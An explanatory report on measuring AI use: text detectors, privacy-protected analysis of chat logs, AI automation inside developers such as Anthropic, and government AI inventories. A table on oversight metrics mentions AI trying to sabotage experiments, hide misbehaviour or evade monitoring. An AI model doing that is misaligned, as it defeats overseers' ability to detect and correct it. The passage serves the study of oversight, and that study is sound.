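The real method uses many words and finds the share of AI-written text that best fits how often they all appear. It works well for large collections because errors about single sentences tend to cancel out. It also doesn't identify any particular author as having used AI. But the estimate will be too high if people pick up these words from AI and use them in their own writing.

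Signs of AI-written text vary widely between types of document. Ansari and colleagues (2026) examined more than 40,000 news articles and found the most AI use at local and college outlets, mainly in the introductions. Denain (2026), of Epoch AI, looked at clinical trial records, court opinions, earnings calls and SEC filings, and found little sign of AI in the SEC filings. Companies that use a lot of AI could still produce such filings if their lawyers rewrite every sentence or reuse most of last year's text.

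### Where text detection fails

Detectors miss AI text that someone has paraphrased or deliberately disguised, although independent evaluations found Pangram more robust than other commercial detectors. They also flag text written by people, and Liang and colleagues found in 2023 that some do so more often when the author isn't a native English speaker. Such uneven errors can distort comparisons between countries or professions even when a detector is accurate on average.

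Even when a detector correctly identifies AI use in a text, the result is hard to interpret. Atkinson and O'Bryan point out that current methods can't reliably distinguish AI drafting from AI editing. An official who writes a report and asks AI to polish the grammar may therefore look the same as one who asks AI to write it. The person using AI may also be a press officer, in which case the result reveals little about the senior officials whose use matters most.

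Many important uses of AI produce no AI-written text that outsiders can examine. AI can write software, search satellite images, rank job applicants or summarise a file for a minister who then writes the decision personally. The insurer's claims tool writes summaries that never leave the company. When it settles a claim by itself, the customer may get only a payment or a standard letter that a person wrote years ago. A detector would therefore find more AI in the marketing department's blog than in the claims department, which has delegated thousands of decisions to the software.

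Text detection would also be easy to game. A government that knew others were measuring its documents could tell staff to rewrite AI drafts or run them through a tool that disguises their origin. Atkinson and O'Bryan think publishing the results could encourage such countermeasures. They also warn that countries might treat a rising score as proof that a rival is advancing quickly, and recommend using the scores mainly to choose which agencies to investigate by other means.

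## How much privacy would better measurement cost?

Researchers can count patents and job postings without intruding on anyone's privacy, because people chose to publish them. AI providers' logs are much better evidence of what people do with AI, but they contain a lot of text that users did not intend researchers to read.

Robot shipment records raise few privacy concerns, since the IFR's confidentiality rule only has to keep competitors from learning each other's sales. An AI log can reveal that a particular person has cancer, is thinking of suing an employer or has pasted in the design of an unreleased product. It can also show a manager how much help an employee needs with ordinary work.

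### What each indicator exposes

The table ranks the indicators by how much harm the raw data could do to people, starting with the least.

| Indicator | What the raw data can expose | About whom |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, electricity and data centres | Costs, capacity and plans for expansion | A few large companies |
| Patents, job postings and published text | Mostly what somebody chose to publish, though a detector may suggest that a named author used AI | Firms, governments and authors |
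| Surveys | Whether a firm or worker uses AI, and roughly what for | Respondents |
| Payment records | Suppliers, budgets and subscriptions | Firms and cardholders |
| Usage records without text | When and how heavily somebody uses AI | Users |
| Conversation text | Illness, legal trouble, trade secrets and the quality of somebody's work | Users, their employers and anyone they write about |

Surveys intrude less on privacy than payment records do because respondents know what they are disclosing and can usually skip a question. Someone who cared mainly about trade secrets would rank the data sources differently, since a rival could use chip figures to estimate an AI developer's costs.

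Conversation text can also expose people who have never used AI. If an employee at the Seoul insurer asks a chatbot how to support a colleague with depression, the log includes information about the colleague's illness. The claims tool sends customers' details to an AI developer every night, although none of them has opened a chat window.

### How Clio groups conversations

Anthropic developed a system called Clio to find out what people use Claude for without its staff reading their conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes four layers of protection. An employee of the insurer might use a private account to ask about the side effects of a leukaemia drug.

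1. A model summarises the conversation and leaves out private details. The summary might be "asks about the side effects of a cancer drug".
2. Clio groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. A thousand conversations from one account would not be enough.
3. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, again with instructions to leave out private information.
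4. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any group that still contains private information.

Analysts who use Clio see only descriptions and numbers for groups of conversations. Tamkin and colleagues tested it on 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final groups. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so money is not the main obstacle to this kind of measurement.

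But the protection depends on models following instructions, and nobody can calculate how likely they are to fail. Liu, Cohen and colleagues say in *Urania* (2025) that Clio is only loosely based on k-anonymity, a standard that hides each person in a group of at least k people who look the same in the data. Readers can also get around minimum group sizes by subtraction. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. Even if Anthropic hides the number with high frustration, anyone can work out that it is one.

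Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from Clio's results, and they failed. They did link one group to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio on artificial medical conversations and found that layered protections like Clio's can leak private information. They dispute that the Imperial audit ruled out such leaks.

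### What researchers can't check

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups design their own studies using Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations, and the researchers received only the grouped results. A Stanford team found that in more than half of the conversations in its study, people delegated consequential tasks to Claude, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo (Anthropic, 2026). So data with strong privacy protections can provide evidence even on delegation.

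The protection also made mistakes harder to find. Claude answers the researchers' questions about each conversation, and a badly worded question can produce misleading categories. Asked what Claude did wrong, for example, it will find some fault, however small, in every conversation. Nobody could read the conversations to catch such errors. Anthropic removed the results of one question from a study by an Oxford team because it strongly suspected that the wording had made them misleading.

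The researchers could first try their questions on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations they were free to read. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's data, and some questions that worked there failed on Claude conversations. A better check would be to ask a few thousand Claude users for permission to read their conversations, then compare human labels with Claude's. These volunteers might not be typical, but their conversations would come from the product being studied.

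The studies also left out business accounts and API customers, so they would have missed the Seoul insurer's company chat account and its claims tool. They could have included only what employees did through private accounts.

### Reporting on teams instead of employees

Employers can often see more than outside researchers. According to Young, Microsoft's Copilot dashboard can export daily and weekly figures for individual users. A manager could use them to find out who needs training, but also to decide whom to dismiss.

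Young proposes that companies report AI use only for groups of at least 50 people. At the insurer, a claims department of 90 would get its own figures, but a legal team of six would not. Young argues that scoring individuals would turn the measurement into surveillance and damage the trust that honest usage data depend on. Works councils, which represent employees in countries such as Germany, would also have good reason to refuse individual scoring. Nobody has tested whether a minimum of 50 is high enough.

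Young's method first assigns each employee to a stage of adoption and then adds up the results. An employer that runs the software itself can therefore see each employee's result, and only its own rules stop a manager from looking. It would be safer for the AI supplier to do the calculation and send the employer only group figures. Even then, if a report showed that one person accounted for 80% of a team's AI use, most of the team would know who it was.

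Once the claims tool runs automatically on a schedule, its log contains little about the insurer's employees but a lot about its customers. A minimum number of employees doesn't protect those customers, so the insurer would need a separate minimum for claims.

### Linking survey answers to usage records

Surveys can collect information about people's jobs and expectations but are poor at measuring how heavily they use AI. Usage records measure use well but reveal little about the user's job or expectations. Linking the two can provide both kinds of information. For its June 2026 report, Anthropic linked each survey respondent to a random sample of up to 20 of their sessions and excluded anyone with fewer than five. Among the linked respondents, only 12% of whom were women, it found that the share of sessions that were automated was 7.3 percentage points lower for women than for men in similar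 occupations. Neither source could have shown this alone.

A linked record is also easier to trace to a person. Thousands of Claude users may be pharmacists, but perhaps only one is a pharmacist in a small country with 30 years' experience who mostly uses Claude at night. When an occupation had few respondents, Anthropic combined it with others similarly exposed to AI, which makes tracing someone less likely but loses some detail.

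Consent matters more for linked records than for simple totals, because people who answer a survey may not expect anyone to look up what they do elsewhere. Anthropic tells participants in its research interviews that it may combine their answers with aggregated summaries of their Claude use. A statistical office could ask firms for similar permission. If the insurer agreed, the office could compare the insurer's survey answers with bills from its AI suppliers to check whether the manager who filled in the questionnaire knew about the claims tool.

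### What confidentiality law protects

Data held by statistical offices has a legal protection that data held by AI companies lacks. Under US law, the Census Bureau may use the answers it collects only for statistics. It may not publish anything that identifies a person or business, or give the answers to the police or tax authorities. An employee who discloses them faces up to five years in prison. EU law likewise limits confidential data collected for European statistics to statistical purposes, unless the person or firm agrees to another use.

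These laws protect businesses as well as people, which weakens the argument that companies cannot share commercially sensitive figures. Statistical offices already collect sales and wages from competing firms without revealing one firm's figures to another.

However, the law doesn't cover a company's ordinary business records. If an AI provider reports figures to the office, the police can still seek a warrant for the logs behind them. Legislation can also remove the protection. The US Congress suspended it during the Second World War, and in 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Treasury Department the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in Washington, D.C. The safest course is therefore for the office never to receive conversation text. It could ask providers for counts by industry and task, and send inspectors to check how the providers produced those counts.

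### How differential privacy works

Differential privacy replaces trust in the people who handle the data with a mathematical limit on what a published result can reveal. A computer adds random noise to each result, so that the result would be almost as likely if any one person's data were missing. A parameter, epsilon (ε), sets the limit. Including one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, or about 2.7 when ε is 1. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise.

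How much noise a result needs depends on how far one person can change it. One person can change a count of users by at most 1, as NIST, the US standards institute, explains. A total of tokens has no such natural limit, so the statistical office has to set a cap and count anything above it as equal to the cap. With the usual method, which draws the noise from a Laplace distribution:

standard deviation of the noise = √2 × largest possible change from one person ÷ ε

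The table applies this to two regions, with ε at 1, an assumed average of 100,000 tokens per user, and a cap of one million.

| Published figure | True value | Standard deviation of the noise | Noise as a share of the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users in a large region | 12,000 | 1.4 | 0.01% |
| Users in a small region | 12 | 1.4 | 12% |
| Tokens in the large region | 1.2 billion | 1.4 million | 0.1% |
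| Tokens in the small region | 1.2 million | 1.4 million | 118% |

The noise is harmless in the large region, but in the small one the published user count would be off by three or more about 5% of the time, and the token total would be too noisy to use.

Each further statistic about the same people uses up some of the privacy limit, because the values of ε add up. If the office wants ε to total 1 over a year of monthly counts, each count can use only a twelfth of it, and the standard deviation of the noise rises from 1.4 to 17. That hardly matters for a count of 12,000 users, but it is larger than a count of 12 itself. The office therefore has to decide in advance which tables are worth publishing.

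Differential privacy can also protect summaries of conversations. In Urania, a system that Liu and colleagues developed at Google, a model picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list. Urania adds noise to the size of each group of conversations and to the group's keyword counts. A model then writes a description of the group from its most common keywords, without seeing the conversations.

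*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM...* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) applied Urania to 2.1 million conversations in which people used Google's Gemini to make or edit images. It kept ε to at most 0.04 across all its statistics, so including any one conversation could change the probability of a result by only about 4%. It could still report that nearly 80% of the conversations about social media and viral trends involved images of people. But the noise added for privacy ruled out precise comparisons of how people worded their prompts for different purposes.

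The guarantee in that study covers each conversation rather than each person. For someone with 100 conversations in the sample, the limit rises to an ε of 4, or a factor of about 55. A company's claim to use differential privacy therefore means little unless the company also publishes ε and states what the guarantee covers. In 2025 NIST finalised guidelines to help organisations evaluate such claims.

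### Why heavy users make intensity harder to publish

As a share of the true value, the noise in the table's token totals is ten times the noise in its user counts, because the cap is ten times the average user's tokens. As AI use becomes more unequal, the cap has to rise relative to the average, which makes the token totals noisier still.

NIST advises setting the cap as low as possible while changing very few data points. That advice can fail badly for AI. Suppose the 12,000 users in the large region average 100,000 tokens over eight weeks, and none exceeds the cap of one million. Then someone moves there with a coding agent like the one that used 3.2 billion tokens in eight weeks. The true total rises from 1.2 billion to 4.4 billion, but the published figure stays near 1.2 billion because only one million of the newcomer's tokens count. Capping one person out of 12,001 therefore leaves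 almost three-quarters of the tokens out of the statistic.

Raising the cap to 3.2 billion would count all of the newcomer's tokens, but the noise would have a standard deviation of 4.5 billion, more than the true total. *Privately Clipping Heavy-Tailed Data* (Joseph and Kulesza, 2026) proposes a method for choosing a cap without revealing who the heaviest users are, which outperformed existing methods on several datasets. A better cap reduces the total error, but there is still a tradeoff between losing heavy users' tokens and adding noise.

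The problem mostly disappears in national figures. If 20 million people averaged 100,000 tokens, even the higher cap would add noise of only about 0.2%. For small regions, the office could publish how many people use fewer than 100,000 tokens, from 100,000 to a million, or more than a million. Each person adds 1 to one of these counts, so the noise in each is again about 1.4. The counts would show roughly how many heavy users a region has, but not how much they use, and the noise would hide a single heavy user.

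### Who else might want the data

Even well-protected statistics require somebody to hold the underlying records, which others may want for their own purposes. Tax inspectors might want to compare the insurer's reported AI spending with its tax return. The insurer might want to know which employees told a survey that they use private accounts. Police might want to search the records for threats.

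AI companies already pass some conversations to the police without being asked. In September 2026, Florida authorities arrested a woman on a charge of making written threats after Anthropic alerted them that she had told Claude she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. In June 2025, OpenAI suspended an account over conversations about gun violence but didn't notify the police. The account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, the following February.

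Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, use these cases to show that both reporting and not reporting can do serious harm. They judge company policies by contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that passing on information has to respect the norms of the setting in which it was shared. A patient who tells a doctor about a drinking problem can expect the doctor to tell a specialist, but not the patient's employer. Whether information may be passed on depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and the conditions under which it is shared. If any of these changes, the transfer needs a new justification.

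Cheon and colleagues use this theory and US confidentiality rules to derive eight criteria for reporting a conversation to the state. Some are strict requirements, such as serious danger to life or physical safety and review by a human. Others, such as an imminent threat and an identifiable target, allow narrow exceptions. They also recommend telling users about the report once the danger has passed, and having the state separately control any use of a conversation to punish the person who wrote it.

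A review of 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI applied the criteria for companies. Only OpenAI limited reports to imminent risks to life or physical safety and stated that humans make the decision. That limit holds only if the document stating it takes precedence over OpenAI's privacy policy, which also allows the company to share data with governments to protect property. None of the six companies disclosed which specific facts lead to a report or stated that it tells users afterwards.

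The policies may differ from what the companies do, and the assumption that AI conversations should stay private is a moral choice rather than a finding. But the same reasoning applies to statistics. A user who accepts that a provider sends counts to a statistical office hasn't agreed to let the office send records to the police.

Mixing these purposes could also make the statistics worse. Cheon and colleagues cite research showing that people viewed fewer Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive subjects after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance. If AI users expected their conversations to reach the police or their employer, some would avoid sensitive subjects or switch to open-weight models, where providers would have no record of their use.

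### When totals are not enough

Most policy questions can be answered without access to anyone's conversations with AI. A labour ministry needs to know how much claims handlers use AI, not which of them use it. If a town has too few claims handlers for a reliable figure, the ministry can combine data from several towns or a whole year. This loses some detail, but the ministry is unlikely to design a retraining programme for a group as small as 12 people.

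Totals don't help a customer who thinks the insurer's software wrongly refused a claim. An investigator would need the documents, the model's output and a record of who made the final decision. That is a serious intrusion, but the customer requested it, and the investigator doesn't need access to anyone else's claims.

Misuse is harder to measure because the people responsible won't volunteer their records. Clio once found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same subject. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together and removed them. Staff could see the pattern in the grouped data, but they had to look at individual accounts to act on it.

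For such work, Anthropic runs a version of Clio without minimum group sizes or the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to accounts. By contrast, Anthropic tells users that the research version gives employees no access to raw conversations. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is no use for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. A security agency looking for one dangerous user would therefore have to seek that user's records from the provider under a warrant.

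## How can AI use inside the companies that build it be tracked?

AI developers use their own models heavily, but most indicators miss that use. No customer is invoiced for it. A survey of firms counts a developer with thousands of agents at work as one adopter, and the usage statistics that developers publish mostly describe customers. Even an exact figure for a developer's research computing wouldn't show how many chips train models and how many run agents that write code for the next model.

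A developer can use a model internally before releasing it, so the strongest models may be in use at a few companies before anyone outside has seen them. Much of this use is for AI research, which could create a feedback loop in which AI improves the software that produces better AI. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that faster research could bring AI's benefits sooner but could also produce dangerous capabilities before anyone has developed defences. If companies needed fewer researchers, fewer people would be able to notice mistakes, and a smaller group would control AI development. Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets.

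### What a company could record

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has taken over AI research and the consequences. Several come from experiments, such as testing whether a model can replicate a research paper, alone or with people. These can give early warning of what AI could do, but they don't measure how much of a company's research AI does. To measure that, the company has to look at its own computing, spending and staff.

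To track its computing, the company would divide the total among training, experiments, customers' requests and inference for its own staff and agents. A classifier could label each job when somebody submits it. If internal inference grew faster than inference for customers, the company would probably be automating more of its research, since growth in the business alone should raise both. But internal inference would also rise relative to customer inference if customers left for a competitor.

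Companies can report spending more easily because it is already in their accounts. The metric is the share of research spending that goes to computing, which should rise as AI replaces paid staff. But the share can also rise when people do the same work as before. Suppose a company spends $6 billion on computing for research and $2 billion on staff and everything else, so that computing's share is 75%. If a larger training run adds $4 billion the next year, the share rises to 83%.

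Software could also track how researchers spend their time by classifying what is on their screens. A shift from writing code to directing and checking agents would be strong evidence of automation. The software would miss work done away from the screen, such as solving a problem on a walk, and staff may reasonably object to having their screens monitored all day.

Other metrics cover how well people oversee the AI:

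| Metric | What the company records | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Permission lists | Which actions AI may take, such as starting a training run, and what human approval each one needs | Staff may approve requests without reading them |
| Defects in AI's work | Errors in a random sample of code and analyses, and whether a person had reviewed the work | Existing checks may catch human errors more reliably than AI errors |
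| Subversion incidents | Cases in which AI tried to sabotage an experiment or hide misbehaviour | AI may evade detection, and a misunderstood instruction can look like sabotage |
| Tests of oversight | How often monitoring catches an AI that staff have told to misbehave | The test may be unrealistic, and it doesn't show whether AI would misbehave without being told to |

Most of the 14 metrics detect automation only after it has happened. They could also miss the most important change. A company might automate nearly every research task and still have to wait for people to choose the direction of the research. If AI then took over that last task, research could speed up dramatically while the metrics barely moved.

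Anthropic has since proposed a shorter list of measurements in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The list covers how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company allocates computing power. The paper includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures.

### Asking the researchers

Staff surveys are among the cheapest of the 14 metrics to collect. A company can ask researchers how much faster they debug code with AI, how many hours it saves them each week, or whether it could replace a newly hired junior colleague. Comparing answers across teams could show whether AI helps researchers working on capabilities more than those working on safety.

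But researchers may overestimate how much a tool helps them while it is new and underestimate its benefit once they are used to the tool. Some will stop mentioning a task once AI does it, because they no longer think of it as part of their job.

To study how AI affected its staff's work, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and held 53 interviews. In its February 2026 risk report, it used a staff survey as part of its case about the risks from automated research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed that case and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the sample size, the framing and the granularity of the questions. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate estimates from surveys of this kind.

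Chan and colleagues suggest a separate survey for high-stakes decisions, such as whether to start a large training run, how to divide computing power between teams, or whether to release a model. Whoever signs off on each one would record whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged. They would also record how important the AI's part was and what oversight it had.

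This comes closer to measuring delegation than surveys of ordinary firms do. Adding the questions to an existing approval form would also help, since people would answer while they still remembered what happened. But the answers would still be subjective, and a research director may not want to admit that the model chose the next experiment. The records would also reveal a company's strategy, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect them confidentially.

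### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

In October 2026, Anthropic published *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), an unusually detailed account of AI use inside a developer. The paper compares the hours AI agents worked with the hours employees worked. Its evidence included employment records, usage telemetry, calendars, internal messages and 17 interviews, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

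The count separates interactive agents, which an employee directs, from autonomous ones. In March 2026, the two kinds together worked more hours than employees for the first time. By August, interactive agents alone worked six hours for every employee hour. In the research teams, the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study.

Because the August figure leaves out autonomous agents, the ratio for all agents must have been higher than six. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), which relies on the Guardian's reporting, gives May as the month when agents began working more hours than employees. This conflicts with the later date, but both could be right if the later one is for interactive agents only.

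Output rose too. Engineers made 5.1 times as many commits (saved sets of changes to code) per person as in December 2025, and Anthropic also closed more sales per representative and processed more contracts. Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't, and found that the adopters added much more code afterwards. Engineers deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than code written by people, which is some evidence that agents weren't adding a lot of bad code. But the engineers didn't adopt agents at random times. Someone about to start a large coding project has more reason to try an agent, and would have written more code that month anyway.

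In *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported for Fortune that junior employees also fell from 21% of technical staff in early 2025 to 14%, and from 27% of new technical hires to 9%. The company tripled in size in a year, so the number of juniors may have grown even as their share fell. If technical staff had tripled from 1,000 to 3,000, for example, the number of juniors would have doubled from 210 to 420.

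In an internal survey in April, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. That supports the explanation that AI reduced junior hiring, but a fast-growing company that can attract experienced engineers might have hired fewer juniors anyway.

Press accounts already differ on what one of the figures measures. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that "meta-work", such as managing and monitoring agents, rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions. Bot Mutiny reports that employees spend 22% of their time managing agents. An employee who uses Claude for a quarter of the day could fit the first description while spending only about 5% of the day on meta-work.

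### Why an agent hour is less stable than a robot

Anthropic's ratio of six agent hours per employee hour looks like an office version of robot density. If South Korea's 1,066 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees all ran day and night and the employees worked 40 hours a week, Korean factories would have about 0.45 robot hours per employee hour. Anthropic's ratio is about 13 times as high, but the number of agent hours depends much more on the counting method than the number of robot hours does.

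Suppose an engineer works eight hours and keeps four agent sessions open for ten hours each. Wilmers and colleagues found that agents spent about 80% of session time waiting for a person. At that rate, each agent would work for two hours and wait for eight.

| What is counted | Agent hours | Agent hours per employee hour |
|---|---|---|
| Time the sessions are open | 40 | 5 |
| Time the agents work | 8 | 1 |
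| Time the agents work, if a second agent spends as long checking each one's results | 16 | 2 |
| Time the agents work, if a new model is twice as fast | 4 | 0.5 |

The engineer gets the same work done in the first, second and fourth rows. How waiting time is counted changes the ratio most. If Anthropic's six hours included waiting, its agents worked for only about 1.2 hours per employee hour, and if they excluded it, the sessions were open for about 30 hours per employee hour. Comparing the ratio with another company's requires knowing which method each used.

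Robot density has weaknesses too, but a factory won't double its robots overnight, while an engineer can start ten more agents in a minute. One Anthropic employee described an "eternal pressure" to "use Claude for everything", and similar pressure led staff at other companies to leave agents running for no useful purpose.

The ratio also doesn't measure whether the agents' hours are useful. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study doesn't cover whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Hochstein points to a more revealing figure, the time a person would need to read what the agents write. Reading a week of agent output would take 12 hours in marketing and communications, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. A week has only 168 hours, so engineers can't be reading everything their agents write, however many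 approvals the records contain. They could still check it with tests or other agents, so a sample of defects would be a useful addition.

### Does more code mean faster research?

A fivefold increase in commits doesn't mean research is going five times as fast. Engineers may split the same work into smaller commits, and research also involves choosing questions, waiting for experiments and interpreting results.

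Kwa, a METR researcher writing on the forum LessWrong, considers what happens if this other work is a strict bottleneck. Suppose a researcher spends half the week coding and half on everything else, and every project needs both in the same proportion. If AI made coding instantaneous, the researcher could spend the whole week on everything else and finish twice as many projects. Code output would double and then stop rising. In general:

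largest possible increase in code = 1 ÷ share of time originally spent on other work

Under this assumption, code could increase fivefold only if other work had taken no more than a fifth of the week. If it had taken more, researchers must be using more code per project than before. They might now build and test ideas they would once have dropped, which is useful but increases progress less than it increases the amount of code. Kwa's broader conclusions about Anthropic depend on modelling assumptions that others at METR dispute, so even people who study the question closely are uncertain how much AI speeds up research.

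### Outside assessors with a desk in the office

Outsiders can't use public data to check a developer's count of its agent hours. Chan and colleagues warn that companies may understate automation for fear of government intervention. A company that sells AI agents also has a reason to exaggerate it. Researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives behind Anthropic's workforce study, which came out when the company was expected to list on the stock market within weeks.

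METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic relied largely on documents and questions. One of them, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, drew on a less redacted version of the risk report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. An evaluator working this way has to know what to ask.

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six METR employees much the same access as its own risk assessment staff. They have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can demand redactions in categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.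 METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

Anthropic also uses the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic and the other companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, so the other signatories may make similar arrangements.

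Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. Both have daily access, but a bank examiner represents a regulator with legal powers, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Hugging Face has an interest in the matter because it is discussing becoming an evaluator for Anthropic.

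METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), an early result of such access, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider with only public figures would have had little basis for either judgement.

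### What the companies keep confidential

Anthropic says it does not publish everything because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that competitors could use to speed up their own work. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk freely, and it listed the important kinds of evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

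Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious, because a method that speeds up AI research would do so at any company that copied it. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed. METR says much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, but other experts who might interpret it differently can't see it, so readers have to trust METR's judgement.

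Confidentiality is a weaker reason for withholding simple totals. Chan and colleagues rate each metric's sensitivity. Competitors could learn little of use from staff surveys, and the share of research spending that goes on computing shows how a budget is structured without exposing any technique. For more sensitive figures, such as how a company divides its computing, they suggest that companies report confidentially to governments and that only industry totals be made public. Because there are so few leading developers, those totals would need a confidentiality rule like the IFR's.

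## What monitoring would governance need?

Governments have collected reports on AI for several years, first from their own agencies and more recently from employers and AI developers. These schemes are new and their coverage is patchy, but they already give a fair idea of which questions get useful answers.

### What governments already collect

US federal agencies must list their uses of AI every year for the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The 2025 list has 3,611 entries, which is 105% more than in 2024 according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), but 69% more according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The percentages differ because GovExec uses a 2024 total of 1,757 and Brookings uses about 2,130.

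Much of the growth also came from NASA. Its entries rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began to include research projects it had previously left out, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA, the increase is about 51% rather than 69%.

The entries give little indication of how much AI the agencies use. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists 20 common uses, such as drafting documents and writing code, that an agency may report once for all its offices. An agency that gives a chatbot to 10,000 employees can therefore report it in a single line. The form for individual entries has fields for the supplier, the purpose and whether the system handles personal data, but none for the number of users or decisions. Only about half of the entries, 1,818, were pilots or working systems, according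 to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

Safety regulators would be most interested in the label "high-impact", which agencies must apply when AI is a principal basis for a consequential decision. In 2025, 445 entries had this label. Agencies had to make these uses meet minimum risk rules by April 2026 or stop them, which gave them a reason to avoid the label. FedScoop reports that several agencies changed their inventories around the deadline, and that some removed the label from certain uses.

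Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries across the two years and found 32 that agencies had moved out of the riskier category, including nine that the Justice Department uses for law enforcement. In more than half of these cases, the agency said that AI wasn't the principal basis for the decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to tell whether AI is part of the decision at all. Even among the deployed uses that agencies kept in the riskier category, more than 85% lacked some of the required risk information.

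The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to report, and other agencies can leave out national security systems. The Justice Department describes its inventory as incomplete because the law restricts what it may share, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*. Atkinson and O'Bryan note that earlier inventories also contained errors and omissions, citing the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress.

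The inventory is still useful, particularly because agencies name their suppliers. GovExec found Microsoft's Copilot in 102 entries and Anthropic's Claude in 25, mostly at the State Department and the health department. When the Trump administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's software, anyone could look up some of the work that would have to change.

Britain has a public register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, in which government bodies describe individual tools. Castellacci used it alongside the US inventory to find real examples of different types of application. Such descriptions are useful for learning what public bodies do with AI, but not how much they use it.

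Australia instead requires each agency to publish a written statement. In *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026) report that in November 2025 they found statements from 101 agencies and none from another 72. The median statement was 498 words. All the statements mentioned compliance with regulations, but only 41% defined AI. The tax office's definition excludes systems that follow fixed rules. A model that learned its rules from data and then applies them unchanged could also fall outside that definition, even though it might have the same flaws as other AI.

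Many Australian agencies that deal with vulnerable people say that a person makes the final decision. They generally don't explain how staff review the AI's output or how often staff overrule it, so a reader can't tell whether a clerk reviews each recommendation carefully or just approves 300 a day.

### The EU's register of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act covers private companies as well as governments. It requires a register of high-risk systems in eight areas, including hiring, education and law enforcement. The duties for these systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). Companies have little reason to register their systems before then, so the register probably won't be a usable source until 2028. The Act also takes full effect that year (European Parliament Research, *AI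 Act*, 2025).

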